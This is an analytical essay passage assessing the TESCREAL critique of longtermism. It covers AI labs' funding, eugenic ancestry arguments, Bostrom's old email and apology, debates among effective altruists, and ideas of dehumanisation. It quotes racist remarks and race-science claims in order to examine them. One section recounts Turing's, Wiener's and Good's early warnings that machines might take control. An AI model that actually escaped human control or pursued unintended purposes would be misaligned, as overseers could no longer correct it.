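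Gleiberman's theory is also hard to refute, because under it warnings about AI count as promotion of AI. She describes the talk of safety as "inoculation", meaning that transhumanists admit their project's flaws to protect it from attack. This may be a fair reading of Bostrom, who warned that AGI could bring doom and still wanted someone to build a safe one, but it fits Yudkowsky's present position poorly, since he wants AI research to stop indefinitely.

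Brennan partly accepts the idea of a bundle. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree about almost all AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will strongly shape the future, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread through space. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders see such shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the seven beliefs as a package, citing, for example, effective altruists who worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

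James Hughes, who wrote the 2002 strategy, and Eli Sennesh were harsher. In June 2023, they argued on the IEET blog that the attack on TESCREAL was a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes spoke from experience, as a transhumanist who had spent years opposing the Extropians' politics, but he also had an interest in defending the movement.

"Conspiracy theory" is a poor description of Gebru and Torres's paper. They work largely from published writings, their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan, and they accept that many people working on AGI do not hold the views they criticize. The label fits Gleiberman's Trojan horse claim better, although much of her evidence was also public.

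In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres replied to the charge of incompatibility. Torres says effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about timing, because many effective altruists think society is not yet ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. But both groups, Torres says, want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

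In the same article, Brennan answers that the two camps disagree about much more than timing. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Brennan concedes that the camps have a lot in common, and compares them to rival kinds of Lutheran.

Movements with a common ancestor can still reject each other's doctrines, as Catholics and Lutherans do, so Sennesh and Hughes's objection doesn't refute common descent. It is a stronger objection to what Gebru and Torres want to infer from that descent. If one descendant of transhumanism wants to build AGI at once and another wants to ban it, then knowing that a person belongs to this family of movements tells us little about what they believe. Torres's reply works only for those who share the goal of a galactic civilisation. Brennan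 says that exceptions are "not uncommon" but gives no figure, and a survey would help more here than further research into intellectual ancestry.

### Who founded and paid for the laboratories

The link between these outlooks and the AI companies is better supported, because investments are documented. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, with early funding from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Hassabis won Thiel's backing after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Legg had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Goertzel co-edited.

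OpenAI followed in 2015, when Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion. Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start it. Former OpenAI staff, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Religion News Service quotes Torres calling Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

Effective altruists provided a much larger share of Anthropic's early funding than of OpenAI's. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist foundation, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, equal to 3 per cent of the original pledges and 0.3 per cent of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested later. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year or so, including $500 million from the FTX group of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a famous effective altruist. That money, however, was an investment, on which he could expect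 a return.

Some of the links are very weak. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's AI company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

Early money can matter more than its size suggests, and DeepMind might never have started without Thiel and Tallinn. So it is reasonable to say that people with these outlooks helped to launch the race. It is a larger claim that the outlooks *drive* the race, because there are other explanations for why it continued. Microsoft, for example, could see a business in ChatGPT without believing in a posthuman future. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

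The goal is also older than the movement. The scientists who launched the field of artificial intelligence in 1955 wanted machines that could perform the most advanced human thought, more than thirty years before the Extropy Institute existed. Vrye Weekblad (2024) traces the addition of "general" to 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. People had long assumed that a machine that could do that would have human-like intelligence. Deep Blue turned out to be good only at chess, so researchers needed a word for what they had originally wanted.

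### The strands the story leaves out

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes the same complaint more generally. He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit it. He added that scholars have engaged with it so little because Gebru and Torres attack their critics on social media. Torres replied that the framework is still new, that a growing number of people use it, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres also thinks people have good reason to be upset, because the movement is so powerful and so often racist. Torres thus answers the complaints about tone and uptake, but not the one about history.

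The omission matters most for the fear of AI, which has its own history. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872, eleven years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. AI safety researchers now call this the alignment problem.

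I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the third piece in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention we ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

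None of these three arguments refers to heredity or depends on a plan to improve human beings. The singularitarians took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, so at least one of the seven outlooks has an important ancestor outside eugenics.

A critic can reply that people at today's AI laboratories learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whatever Turing had said. This is largely true, and it helps explain how OpenAI came to exist. But it matters much less to whether the fear is justified, because the merit of Wiener's point about purposes doesn't depend on who passed it on to Altman.

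### What descent can show

Judging a view by its origins without considering the reasons for it is called the genetic fallacy. (The name comes from "genesis", not from genes.) The argument from ancestry would be a clear example if it relied only on the view's intellectual history.

Huxley's career shows why. He was the first director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, and in a pamphlet on its philosophy he asked it to ensure that eugenics was studied carefully. He also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. Both organisations are more directly connected to him than any AI company is, and we still judge them by what they do now.

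The same goes for statistics. Galton developed correlation and regression to study heredity. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* describes how, in 1910, the president of the Eugenics Education Society urged Galton's statistical followers and the followers of Mendel to stop quarrelling, because eugenics needed both. The next year R. A. Fisher, later the most influential statistician of the century, spoke on heredity to the Cambridge University Eugenics Society while still an undergraduate. Researchers who test algorithms for racial bias now rely on methods that Fisher developed or made popular.

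The comparison helps longtermists only up to a point. People with opposite aims can use the same significance test, but transhumanism is itself an aim, so it is more likely to carry its founders' values. We should therefore ask whether someone who rejects eugenics could still have good reason to accept each inherited idea. Correlation and Wiener's warning easily pass this test, but Bostrom's worry about "dysgenic" pressures does not, because it makes little sense without the assumption that the wrong people are having too many children.

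The argument from ancestry can also be used against almost anyone. Early eugenics attracted many liberals and socialists, including H. G. Wells, so much of the modern left also has eugenicists among its intellectual ancestors. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the method to Gebru and Torres, looking for the older roots of their hostility to technology. One participant in the discussion agreed that the post probably worked better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll", which seems a fair description.

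Origins count as evidence when people may have inherited something harmful along with the ideas. Gebru and Torres say that they inherited prejudice. But when Gebru and Torres write "as a result", they are making a causal claim, and quotations from leading figures cannot establish it, however ugly they are. We would have to know whether such attitudes are more common in this movement than among other engineers and investors of similar background, and whether the eugenic ancestry explains the difference.

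The concept of intelligence is the better candidate for a harmful inheritance from eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, restates Gebru and Torres's argument as the claim that the TESCREAL bundle relies on first-wave eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence. If so, present-day AI research would be relying on a eugenic idea, and it would not be a fallacy to point that out.

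The concept of intelligence has a mixed history. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he objected to treating a score as a fixed quantity. But Galton's admirers made intelligence into a single, largely inherited trait on which everyone could be ranked. Contributors to the first book on AGI, in 2007, noted that "general intelligence" was an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked IQ to race and class.

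The definitions that AGI researchers use owe less to Galton than this suggests. Globaia collects four, none of which mentions heredity. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goertzel and his co-editor describe a program that solves varied problems and controls itself. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe an algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. The definition that comes closest to ranking people is from Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term and compares the machine with a "smart, well-educated human".

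The argument that AI might kill everyone requires only a machine that is better than we are at planning and achieving its aims. It doesn't depend on whether, or why, some people are cleverer than others. Similarly, a chess program's victory over Kasparov is not evidence about how chess talent is distributed among people.

The inheritance is easier to see in how effective altruists have sometimes assessed people. According to Globaia, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score called PELTIV, for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", which depended partly on IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that people could earn points only for an IQ above 120 and would lose points for an IQ of 100. The score gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to those working on AI.

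PELTIV did not concern who should have children, so it was not eugenic on either definition. But it did rank people using IQ, a measure that eugenicists had popularised for the same purpose, and this gives real support to the critics' suspicion of the concept of intelligence.

One can also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that machines could have more and more of. If that doubt is right, it weakens some arguments about superintelligence, regardless of whether the idea came from Galton.

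## What leading figures have said about heredity, intelligence and race

Critics who say that longtermists hold discriminatory views rely mostly on a few documents, and the best known are by Nick Bostrom.

### "Dysgenic" pressures

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a four-paragraph entry on intelligence and fertility under "crunches", his word for outcomes in which people survive but never reach the posthuman stage. He wrote that an advanced civilisation might depend on having enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places people who achieved more intellectually seemed to have fewer children. Over a long enough time, he wrote, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he named *homo philoprogenitus*, lover of many offspring.

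Bostrom then gave three reasons not to worry much. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although nobody had settled whether the rise reflected real gains in important abilities. Parents would soon be able to give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. And human evolution was too slow to have much effect before other developments made the problem irrelevant.

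He listed the dangers in each group roughly from most to least probable. This one came third of the four crunches he named, after the exhaustion of natural resources and a world government that stops progress. He thought crunches as a group were much less likely than "bangs", or sudden disasters, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

Bostrom listed dysgenic pressures as an existential risk, but thought them a minor one. He proposed no policy in the entry and did not mention race. The entry is still open to criticism because he never questioned that civilisation suffers if less clever people have more children, and only doubted that this would happen fast enough to matter. His second reassurance, that parents choosing genes for intelligence would offset the trend, also relied on a form of liberal eugenics.

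### MacAskill and Ord on changing humanity

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have written about altering human beings without mentioning dysgenic decline. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggested that reaching our full potential would probably turn us into something beyond present-day humanity, and that preserving humanity as it is for ever could waste most of that potential. He wanted humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what it should become. This is a cautious form of transhumanism that does not involve judging which people should have children.

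MacAskill brings up genetics in *What We Owe the Future* when he discusses technological stagnation. If populations shrink, there will be fewer researchers, and he suggests that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability, or engineering people to be better at research, could make up for the shortfall. He describes this as something that might happen and does not propose a programme to do it.

MacAskill's passage is the closer of the two to the older eugenics. Agar's liberal eugenicist selects genes for the child's sake, whereas the clones in MacAskill's example would exist to advance science, which is a goal for the population. But MacAskill ranks people only by how much research they could do, and someone can think a society needs more physicists without thinking physicists' lives are worth more.

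### The email and the apology

In the mid-1990s, while a student in London, Bostrom posted an email to the Extropians' mailing list in a discussion of offensive styles of communication. Gault and Pearson (2023) reported in *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* that he asserted that Black people are "more stupid than whites", added "I like that sentence and think it is true", and used a racial slur. He used the slur when spelling out what he thought most people would hear in such a sentence.

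Bostrom made the email public himself in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January, he called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it.

He then called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in "cognitive capacity". He said he had given many thousands of pounds to charities that fight this inequality, including the Iodine Global Network. He said he was no expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, had no particular interest in the question and would leave it to others.

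On eugenics, he answered "No, not as the term is commonly understood", and referred to the atrocities of the last century. He acknowledged that bioethicists sometimes use the word for things like genetic screening in IVF, and said he would favour some of these uses and oppose others. He generally supports wide parental choice, including some enhancement, which matches what he has published.

Critics of the apology included people in Bostrom's own field. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* said that everyone had condemned the email, but that some effective altruists could not see what was wrong with an apology that contained no factual error. It argued that people should judge an apology by how well it apologises, and that this was one of the worst its author had seen. Habiba Banu, in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, called the apology "defensively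 couched", pointing to its emphasis on the email's age.

The more serious complaint is about the question Bostrom left open. The post *Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* said that his remarks on genetics sounded like a "dog-whistle" and that he still seemed to hold such views to some degree. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2023), a think tank that studies the same kinds of danger as Bostrom does, called the idea of a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence harmful and scientifically dubious. It argued that people should generally not entertain the idea except to oppose it.

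One participant in the discussion of Banu's post replied that Bostrom had no duty to lie about his view of an ambiguous body of evidence. That defence depends on the evidence being ambiguous, which the institute disputes. But the charge of a dog-whistle also goes too far, since saying you don't know whether a claim is true is different from endorsing it. It is fair to call the apology incomplete, because a reader can't tell how much of the email's factual claim Bostrom now thinks is false.

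Oxford University, where Bostrom worked, investigated the matter and wrote to him on 10 August 2023. In an extract he added to his apology, the investigators said that they "do not consider you to be a racist" and that they believed his apology was sincere. This is the only formal finding about his attitudes. It is some evidence, but the public knows it through a passage that Bostrom chose, with an ellipsis in the middle, which cannot show how thorough the investigation was.

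### Do all people count equally?

On 12 January 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism said in a one-paragraph statement that effective altruism rests on "the core belief that all people count equally", and it condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible".

The statement started an argument among effective altruists, much of it about that first sentence. In what became the top comment, a user posting as Habryka denied that this was a core belief of effective altruism. He pointed out that economists who measure health in years of good-quality life usually put more value on saving the young than the old. He added that some minds might matter more because they can feel more happiness or suffering.

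Other users answered that he had misread the sentence. One explained that counting people equally means treating no one's wellbeing as more important than anyone else's. A British nationalist rejects this principle when he prefers a small benefit for Britons to a large one for foreigners. An effective altruist who accepts it can still spend more on a child than on a ninety-year-old if the child has more years to gain. The centre replied that it had intended this meaning.

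Habryka agreed that, in practice, "different people are basically worth the same", but his reason was that human minds don't vary very much. He saw no core principle of effective altruism that would stop someone from giving more or less moral consideration to a person with a substantially different "cognitive makeup". For a critic, this exchange is better evidence than the old email because it is recent and concerns moral worth directly. Many readers also evidently approved of the comment that began it, although one participant suspected they were mainly defending a man they admired.

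The centre later said that it had first written the paragraph as a quotation for journalists, that posting it on the forum had been a mistake, and that it had not meant to imply that Bostrom rejected equality. It also revised its introductory essay to make clear that its principles are closer to "core hypotheses" than to fixed commitments. This was candid, but it made the statement less reassuring, because an organisation could in theory revise a hypothesis about equality. The centre had also trialled PELTIV, the score that deducted points for an IQ of 100.

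### The Manifest conference

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After the June 2024 event in Berkeley, the Guardian reported that several of the festival's invited speakers were racist. Austin Chen, an organiser who had invited roughly 40 of the 60 or so special guests, replied in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He listed the 57 speakers named on the festival's website, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the statistician Nate Silver and the philosopher Agnes Callard, and asked readers to judge for themselves.

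In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Chen explained the invitations that had drawn complaints. He invited Richard Hanania, a political writer with a mostly right-wing audience, because Hanania had publicly defended prediction markets. He also invited Simone and Malcolm Collins because they campaign for higher birth rates, which Chen supports. He invited Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote "Defending eugenics", because he had heard him speak about screening embryos and was impressed that the technology might be close.

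He said he found some of Hanania's posts on Twitter "quite distasteful" but stood by every invitation. He thought having something to add mattered much more than having "no skeletons in their closet". *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's account in Quillette, compared the weekend to a family reunion and called the Guardian's work "truly lamentable journalism".

A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank answered that he was just the sort of person Manifest should want, and that he stayed away because of speakers like Hanania. Chen had worried about this before the event, when he and the other organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people, who might put reasonable people off coming. He tried to balance them with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have done more of this.

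Their exchange also shows that second-hand accusations can be unreliable. The forecaster first accused Hanania of thinking gender-neutral pronouns are worse than genocide. He withdrew this after others read the essay he had cited and found that Hanania was describing his own priorities as "deranged". He did not withdraw a second accusation, that Hanania had called Black people animals in a tweet. Hanania told another participant that he had meant criminals and people who make excuses for them, and that he had written the tweet without thinking. At least one reader who knew Hanania's earlier writing still thought the racist reading was the natural one.

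Manifest is weak evidence about effective altruists in general. One anonymous attendee thought that fairly few of them were there and that it was more of a rationalist event. But the attendee also said that the controversial speakers had attracted a significant number of people who came mainly for controversial topics, especially eugenics, and who cautiously tested how strangers would respond to talk of racial differences. This supports the narrower criticism that the organisers made room for such people, and that Chen's policy of overlooking skeletons in people's closets gave him little reason to turn them away.

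### "Human biodiversity"

Supporters of the claim that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence call it "human biodiversity", while most critics call it race science. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (Hicks 2024) defines race science as research, scientific or pseudoscientific, that people can use for scientific racism, which means justifying racial inequality or colonialism by appeal to the authority of science. On this definition, a person can promote race science without racist intentions.

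David Thorstad, a co-editor of *Essays on Longtermism* who runs a blog critical of effective altruism, has written the most systematic account of the place of "human biodiversity" among rationalists and effective altruists. One part of his series goes through the writings of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blogs many in both groups read. Thorstad documents Alexander's years of sympathetic interest in the idea, including a leaked email about it and praise for writers who promote it.

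Some of Alexander's readers replied that Thorstad had mistaken jokes for opinions. When Alexander was asked what he would do if he woke up as Donald Trump, he named an imaginary government with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, in charge of welfare. Thorstad found the choice troubling. Alexander also gave the Treasury to Bitcoin's unidentified inventor and the Department of Labor to Bernie Sanders, so it is hard to know how much to read into any one name. Other readers thought Thorstad had been unfair to Project Prevention, a charity Alexander had supported that pays drug users to be sterilised or use long-term contraception. Most of its clients are white, and its founder, who had adopted children of addicts, appears to have wanted to spare other children harm.

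These replies weaken some of the examples but do not remove the pattern. A long-standing reader who had lost patience with Alexander over this subject noted that Alexander gave some of these views a moderate probability in a review of a book by Hanania. The reader thought that nobody who followed Alexander closely could believe he rejected them.

Critics also objected that Thorstad never shows the claims to be false. But he was asking who takes them seriously, which he could answer without settling whether they are true. He also argues that discussing human biodiversity does harm in itself, and a comment from one of Alexander's own far-right readers supports him. The commenter said that arguments about IQ were useful for recruiting people who still believed in equal moral standards for everyone. Once they accepted that groups differ by nature, he expected many of them to move on to racial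 loyalty. A community that prides itself on discussing any claim calmly is an obvious target for this tactic.

Some of the material has also reached the Effective Altruism Forum, where one pseudonymous author relied on *Mankind Quarterly*. Until 2015 the journal was run by Roger Pearson, whom the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation, describes as a defender of "Aryan" superiority. When a reader objected, the author replied that the beliefs of a journal's founders were a very weak reason to dismiss an article published in 2022. Longtermists give the same reply to the argument from ancestry, but it works less well here. Readers rely on a journal's editors to check its articles, so a racist editor is direct evidence that the checking was poor.

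No one knows how many effective altruists hold such views. In the discussion *Does it matter that some EAs think Black people are stupider*, one person said that having promoted human biodiversity was one of the biggest regrets of their life, and that it was unacceptable that powerful people in the movement believed in it. The next person to reply questioned whether many did.

### What the surveys can say

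The 2024 EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities analysed, has the latest data on the movement's membership. Of the respondents, 68.8 per cent were men, 26.3 per cent women and 4 per cent non-binary, with a higher proportion of women among more recent recruits. Some 75 per cent were white, a slightly smaller share than in earlier surveys. The median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. Many respondents had attended top universities, and most placed themselves on the left or centre-left.

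The survey's organisers cannot draw a random sample, because nobody has a list of effective altruists. According to Ballan in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the results on which causes members favour come from about 1,850 people, all of whom chose to take part. In *Demographics*, Rethink Priorities warns that many effective altruists do not respond and that the response rate probably differs between groups. Surveying the general public would not solve the problem. In a survey of about 6,000 Americans, only about 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and no more than three seemed to have any real involvement in it.

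The survey also misses anyone who has already left. If arguments about race and IQ drove some Black members away, the results would show only a whiter movement, just as they would if the movement had failed to recruit them.

These statistics on who belongs to the movement and how they vote are a poor guide to what members think about race. A mostly white and male group can hold egalitarian views, and being left-wing does not rule out prejudice, since some early socialists supported eugenics. Measuring attitudes would take an anonymous survey with direct questions. The documents show that some influential people have said racist things or taken race science seriously, but not that such views are typical. Others in the movement objected strongly.

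### When prejudice affects an argument

Even if Bostrom still believed everything in his old email, his warning about a badly programmed superintelligence would be as good as before. We can test this as we would test ideas inherited from eugenicists, by removing the suspect belief and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Deleting the entry on dysgenic pressures from his 2002 paper would remove one minor danger and leave the other entries unaffected.

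The test works less well where readers have to trust an author's judgement instead of following the reasoning. Existential-risk research depends heavily on such judgements, including probability estimates that nobody can verify and decisions about which dangers deserve study. It also depends on a view of what a good future would be. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2002, writing that some existential risks cannot be identified "unless we know what is 'desirable'". An author who thought some kinds of people inferior could leave them out of the desirable future without mentioning them. So critics have good reason to look closely at who defines humanity's potential.

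Prejudice within a movement can also do harm even if all the movement's arguments are valid. Influential people decide whom it hires and funds, and they affect who feels welcome at its events. The forecaster who avoided Manifest, for example, did so without disputing the mathematics of prediction markets.

An argument shows eugenic influence most clearly when it uses measured intelligence as a substitute for a person's value. PELTIV, a score for people's usefulness to the movement, came close to this because it could easily become a judgement of who matters.

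Habryka's argument goes further, because it makes equality depend on a finding that human minds are much alike. He accepts the finding and so reaches the ordinary conclusion that people are worth about the same. Someone who believed the claims of human biodiversity could accept his reasoning, reject the finding and conclude that some races matter less. One of Habryka's critics quoted Jeremy Bentham's rule that each is "to count for one and none for more than one", which does not support that conclusion.

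## What dehumanisation is, and how it differs from low priority

Defenders of longtermism often answer the charge of dehumanisation with Bentham's rule that each person counts for one. Whether that is a good answer depends on what dehumanisation is. Roughly, to dehumanise people is to regard or treat them as less than fully human. But psychologists, moral philosophers and critics of colonialism use the word for different things, and someone can be guilty of one without being guilty of the others.

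### What psychologists measure

In 2006 the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of dehumanisation. The animalistic form denies people the qualities that we think set humans apart from other animals, such as reason, self-control and a moral sense. A cartoon of immigrants as rats is an example. The mechanistic form denies people the qualities that set humans apart from machines, such as emotion, warmth and individuality, as when an employer thinks of workers as interchangeable parts. Eugenicists who wrote about the "feeble-minded" dehumanised them in the animalistic way. Critics of longtermists' arithmetic about trillions of lives usually have something closer to the mechanistic form in mind.

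Nour Kteily and his colleagues later devised a much blunter test, the "Ascent of Man" scale. They showed people the familiar drawing of human evolution, which runs from a stooping, ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asked them to rate where various groups belong on it, from 0 to 100. Many American respondents openly rated Muslims as less evolved than Americans.

These measures assess what a person believes other people are like. They don't show how much the person would spend to help those people, or whether they would harm them for a good cause.

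### Means and containers

Moral philosophers worry more about how we treat people. Kant's rule was to treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, never merely as a means but always also as an end. Hiring a plumber uses the plumber as a means, which is fine because the plumber has agreed and can leave. Trapping the plumber in the house until the pipes are fixed would break the rule, even if the person doing it fully accepts that plumbers are human. The philosopher Kate Manne has argued that much cruelty even depends on seeing the victim as human, since it makes no sense to humiliate a thing.

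A subtler complaint is that some theories treat people as containers of value. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the view that we should always produce the greatest total wellbeing, does not take seriously the distinction between persons. It makes sense for me to put up with pain at the dentist today for the sake of my teeth next year, because the same person suffers and benefits. A utilitarian reasons this way about a whole society, where the person who suffers may get nothing in return. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan compared the people in such a theory to cups. What matters is the liquid in them, and we may pour it from one to another if that leaves more overall. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) quotes a similar complaint from Pope John Paul II, that utilitarianism is a civilisation "of 'things' and not of 'persons'".

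Bentham's rule does not answer this complaint, since Regan's cups could all be the same size. But the complaint applies to some longtermist arguments much more than to others. The philosopher Alice Crary points out in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermists usually reject the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding more happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Someone who wants a larger future population because it would hold more wellbeing does seem to be treating people as cups. But it is possible to value new lives without thinking this way, as parents can when they welcome a child for the child's own sake. A person who wants to stop an AI from killing the people now alive does not need any view about neutrality.

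### Wynter's "Man" and systemic dehumanisation

*Whose Safety?* summarises the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter's account of who people have in mind when they talk about humanity. Christian Europe had defined the human by contrast with God and the supernatural. When Europeans came to think of themselves in secular terms, they needed another contrast, and they found it in a supposedly subhuman "other", a category to which they assigned Black and Indigenous peoples. The white, middle-class man, whom Wynter calls "Man", became the model for everyone. She calls this the "overrepresentation" of Man, because his wellbeing now passes for the wellbeing of the whole species. On this account, people can dehumanise others without holding a low opinion of them, simply by thinking of people like themselves when they say "humanity".

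*Whose Safety?* applies the idea to AI safety, where researchers decide which harms count as catastrophes and which as mere bias, and where, by its count, only 8 of 2,182 papers mention race. I think preventing extinction can hardly be for Man alone, since an AI that killed everyone would kill Black people too, but this argument doesn't extend to disasters that humanity would survive. The catastrophes that Bostrom called "endurable" are endurable only for the people who live through them. If the survivors of such a disaster were mostly in rich countries, "humanity survived" would be a statement about them, and Wynter's question about who stands in for the human would be fair.

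Her criticism extends beyond AI safety. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that other scholars have used it against AI ethics, which they say treats moral problems as abstract puzzles with the same answer everywhere.

Alexander Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, uses "systemic dehumanization" to mean, roughly, that competitive economies and the technologies they produce treat people as resources to measure and use, whatever anyone involved intends. A warehouse that times its workers' every movement would be an example. Thomas thinks transhumanist ambitions would make such treatment worse. But this definition is so broad that it fits most large institutions, including tax offices and aid agencies. To use it against longtermism, a critic would have to show that longtermist ideas add to the dehumanization that competition and bureaucracy already cause.

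### Four things to tell apart

Much of the argument about longtermism runs together four things that need different evidence:

- **Denying equal worth.** A slaveholder believes that an enslaved woman's pain matters less than his own.
- **Using people as means.** In a case that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a surgeon kills one patient and uses his organs to save five others.
- **Giving people's problems low priority.** A health minister who can afford one campaign this year vaccinates children against measles and leaves cataract operations until next year.
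- **Leaving people out of view.** American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it referred too few Black patients. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost, and hospitals had been spending less on Black patients who were just as ill.

Thomson's surgeon may well value all six patients equally. He kills one to save the other five because he counts them equally and five is more than one. So even if longtermists value everyone equally, they might still be willing to sacrifice someone. Many of them do accept side constraints, which are moral limits, such as rights, that nobody may break merely to produce a better outcome, but that commitment is separate from valuing everyone equally.

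The algorithm's designers chose a convenient measure and didn't check which patients it missed. They could have done this without thinking less of Black patients, or even deciding that their illnesses could wait.

### When low priority amounts to denial

Medical triage is the standard example of low priority without disrespect. After a train crash, a nurse sends a woman who is bleeding heavily straight to surgery and asks a man with a broken arm to wait. Another man has injuries that nobody could repair in time, so he gets pain relief and no operation. The nurse has not judged that either man matters less than the woman. If either man had her injury and she had his, the nurse would treat him first. The man with the broken arm is still treated, usually the same night.

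Low priority means something different when the same people wait year after year and the reasons keep changing. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent pipe corrosion, and lead got into people's homes. Residents complained from the start about the colour and smell. That October, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding the parts. The residents, most of them Black and about 40 per cent of them poor, waited another year for the city to change the supply. The factory got clean water a year before the families living around it, which is evidence about whose interests counted, even if no official said or thought that the residents counted for less. In 2017 the Michigan Civil Rights Commission attributed the crisis partly to systemic racism.

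Some of the best-known statements on AI risk are rankings of threats. *Whose Safety?* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told Rolling Stone that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing us is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. It also quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Neither man says that victims of discrimination are worth less. A strong longtermist would also give low priority to rich people's problems, and would rank a cure for baldness even lower than a cure for malaria.

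Still, Tegmark's reason would apply equally well next year and in fifty years, against any problem short of extinction. In triage, the man with the broken arm moves up the queue as the nurse treats the others, or if he gets worse. If the far future always outweighs the present by a factor of thousands, poor people alive today might never reach the front, however badly off they became. That would not be ordinary triage, and it would not quite be Flint either, because the reason would not change to suit the powerful. In practice, many effective altruists still pay for bed nets, so the queue does move. But someone who took strong longtermism as a complete guide to giving would struggle to tell a person with malaria when their turn would come.

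### Crary's objection to moral accounting

Crary thinks that the accounting itself is at fault. She says longtermists and effective altruists assume that they can survey wellbeing dispassionately, from no particular standpoint, and compare it across countries, species and centuries. She objects that this hides the causes of a great deal of suffering. Violence against Indigenous people, for example, has a history, and institutions keep reproducing it. Someone who records only the resulting loss of welfare will not understand what is wrong or how to put it right. She adds that unjust institutions survive partly by obscuring the suffering they cause, so a method that ignores those institutions strengthens them. She says explicitly that her objections are not fundamentally about longtermism's founders being white men at an elite university, or about the racist statements some of them have made.

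Crary's main example is climate change. Ord writes that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented global calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees. Crary finds it appalling to treat the difference between killing billions of people and killing everyone as the important one. The harm already falls disproportionately on Indigenous and other racialised groups, and she says that a theory which makes that harm seem less urgent has a racist strain, whatever its adherents feel. She notes that MacAskill calls the damage heating could do to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice", but complains that he presents it as something that may happen later and then drops the subject.

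There is a little evidence against the idea that longtermist beliefs make people indifferent to the climate. Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023), in *Why Do Longtermists Care about Protecting the Environment?*, surveyed 784 Americans and found that longtermist beliefs were associated with pro-climate attitudes. But they surveyed members of the public, whereas Crary is criticising how two philosophers rank risks.

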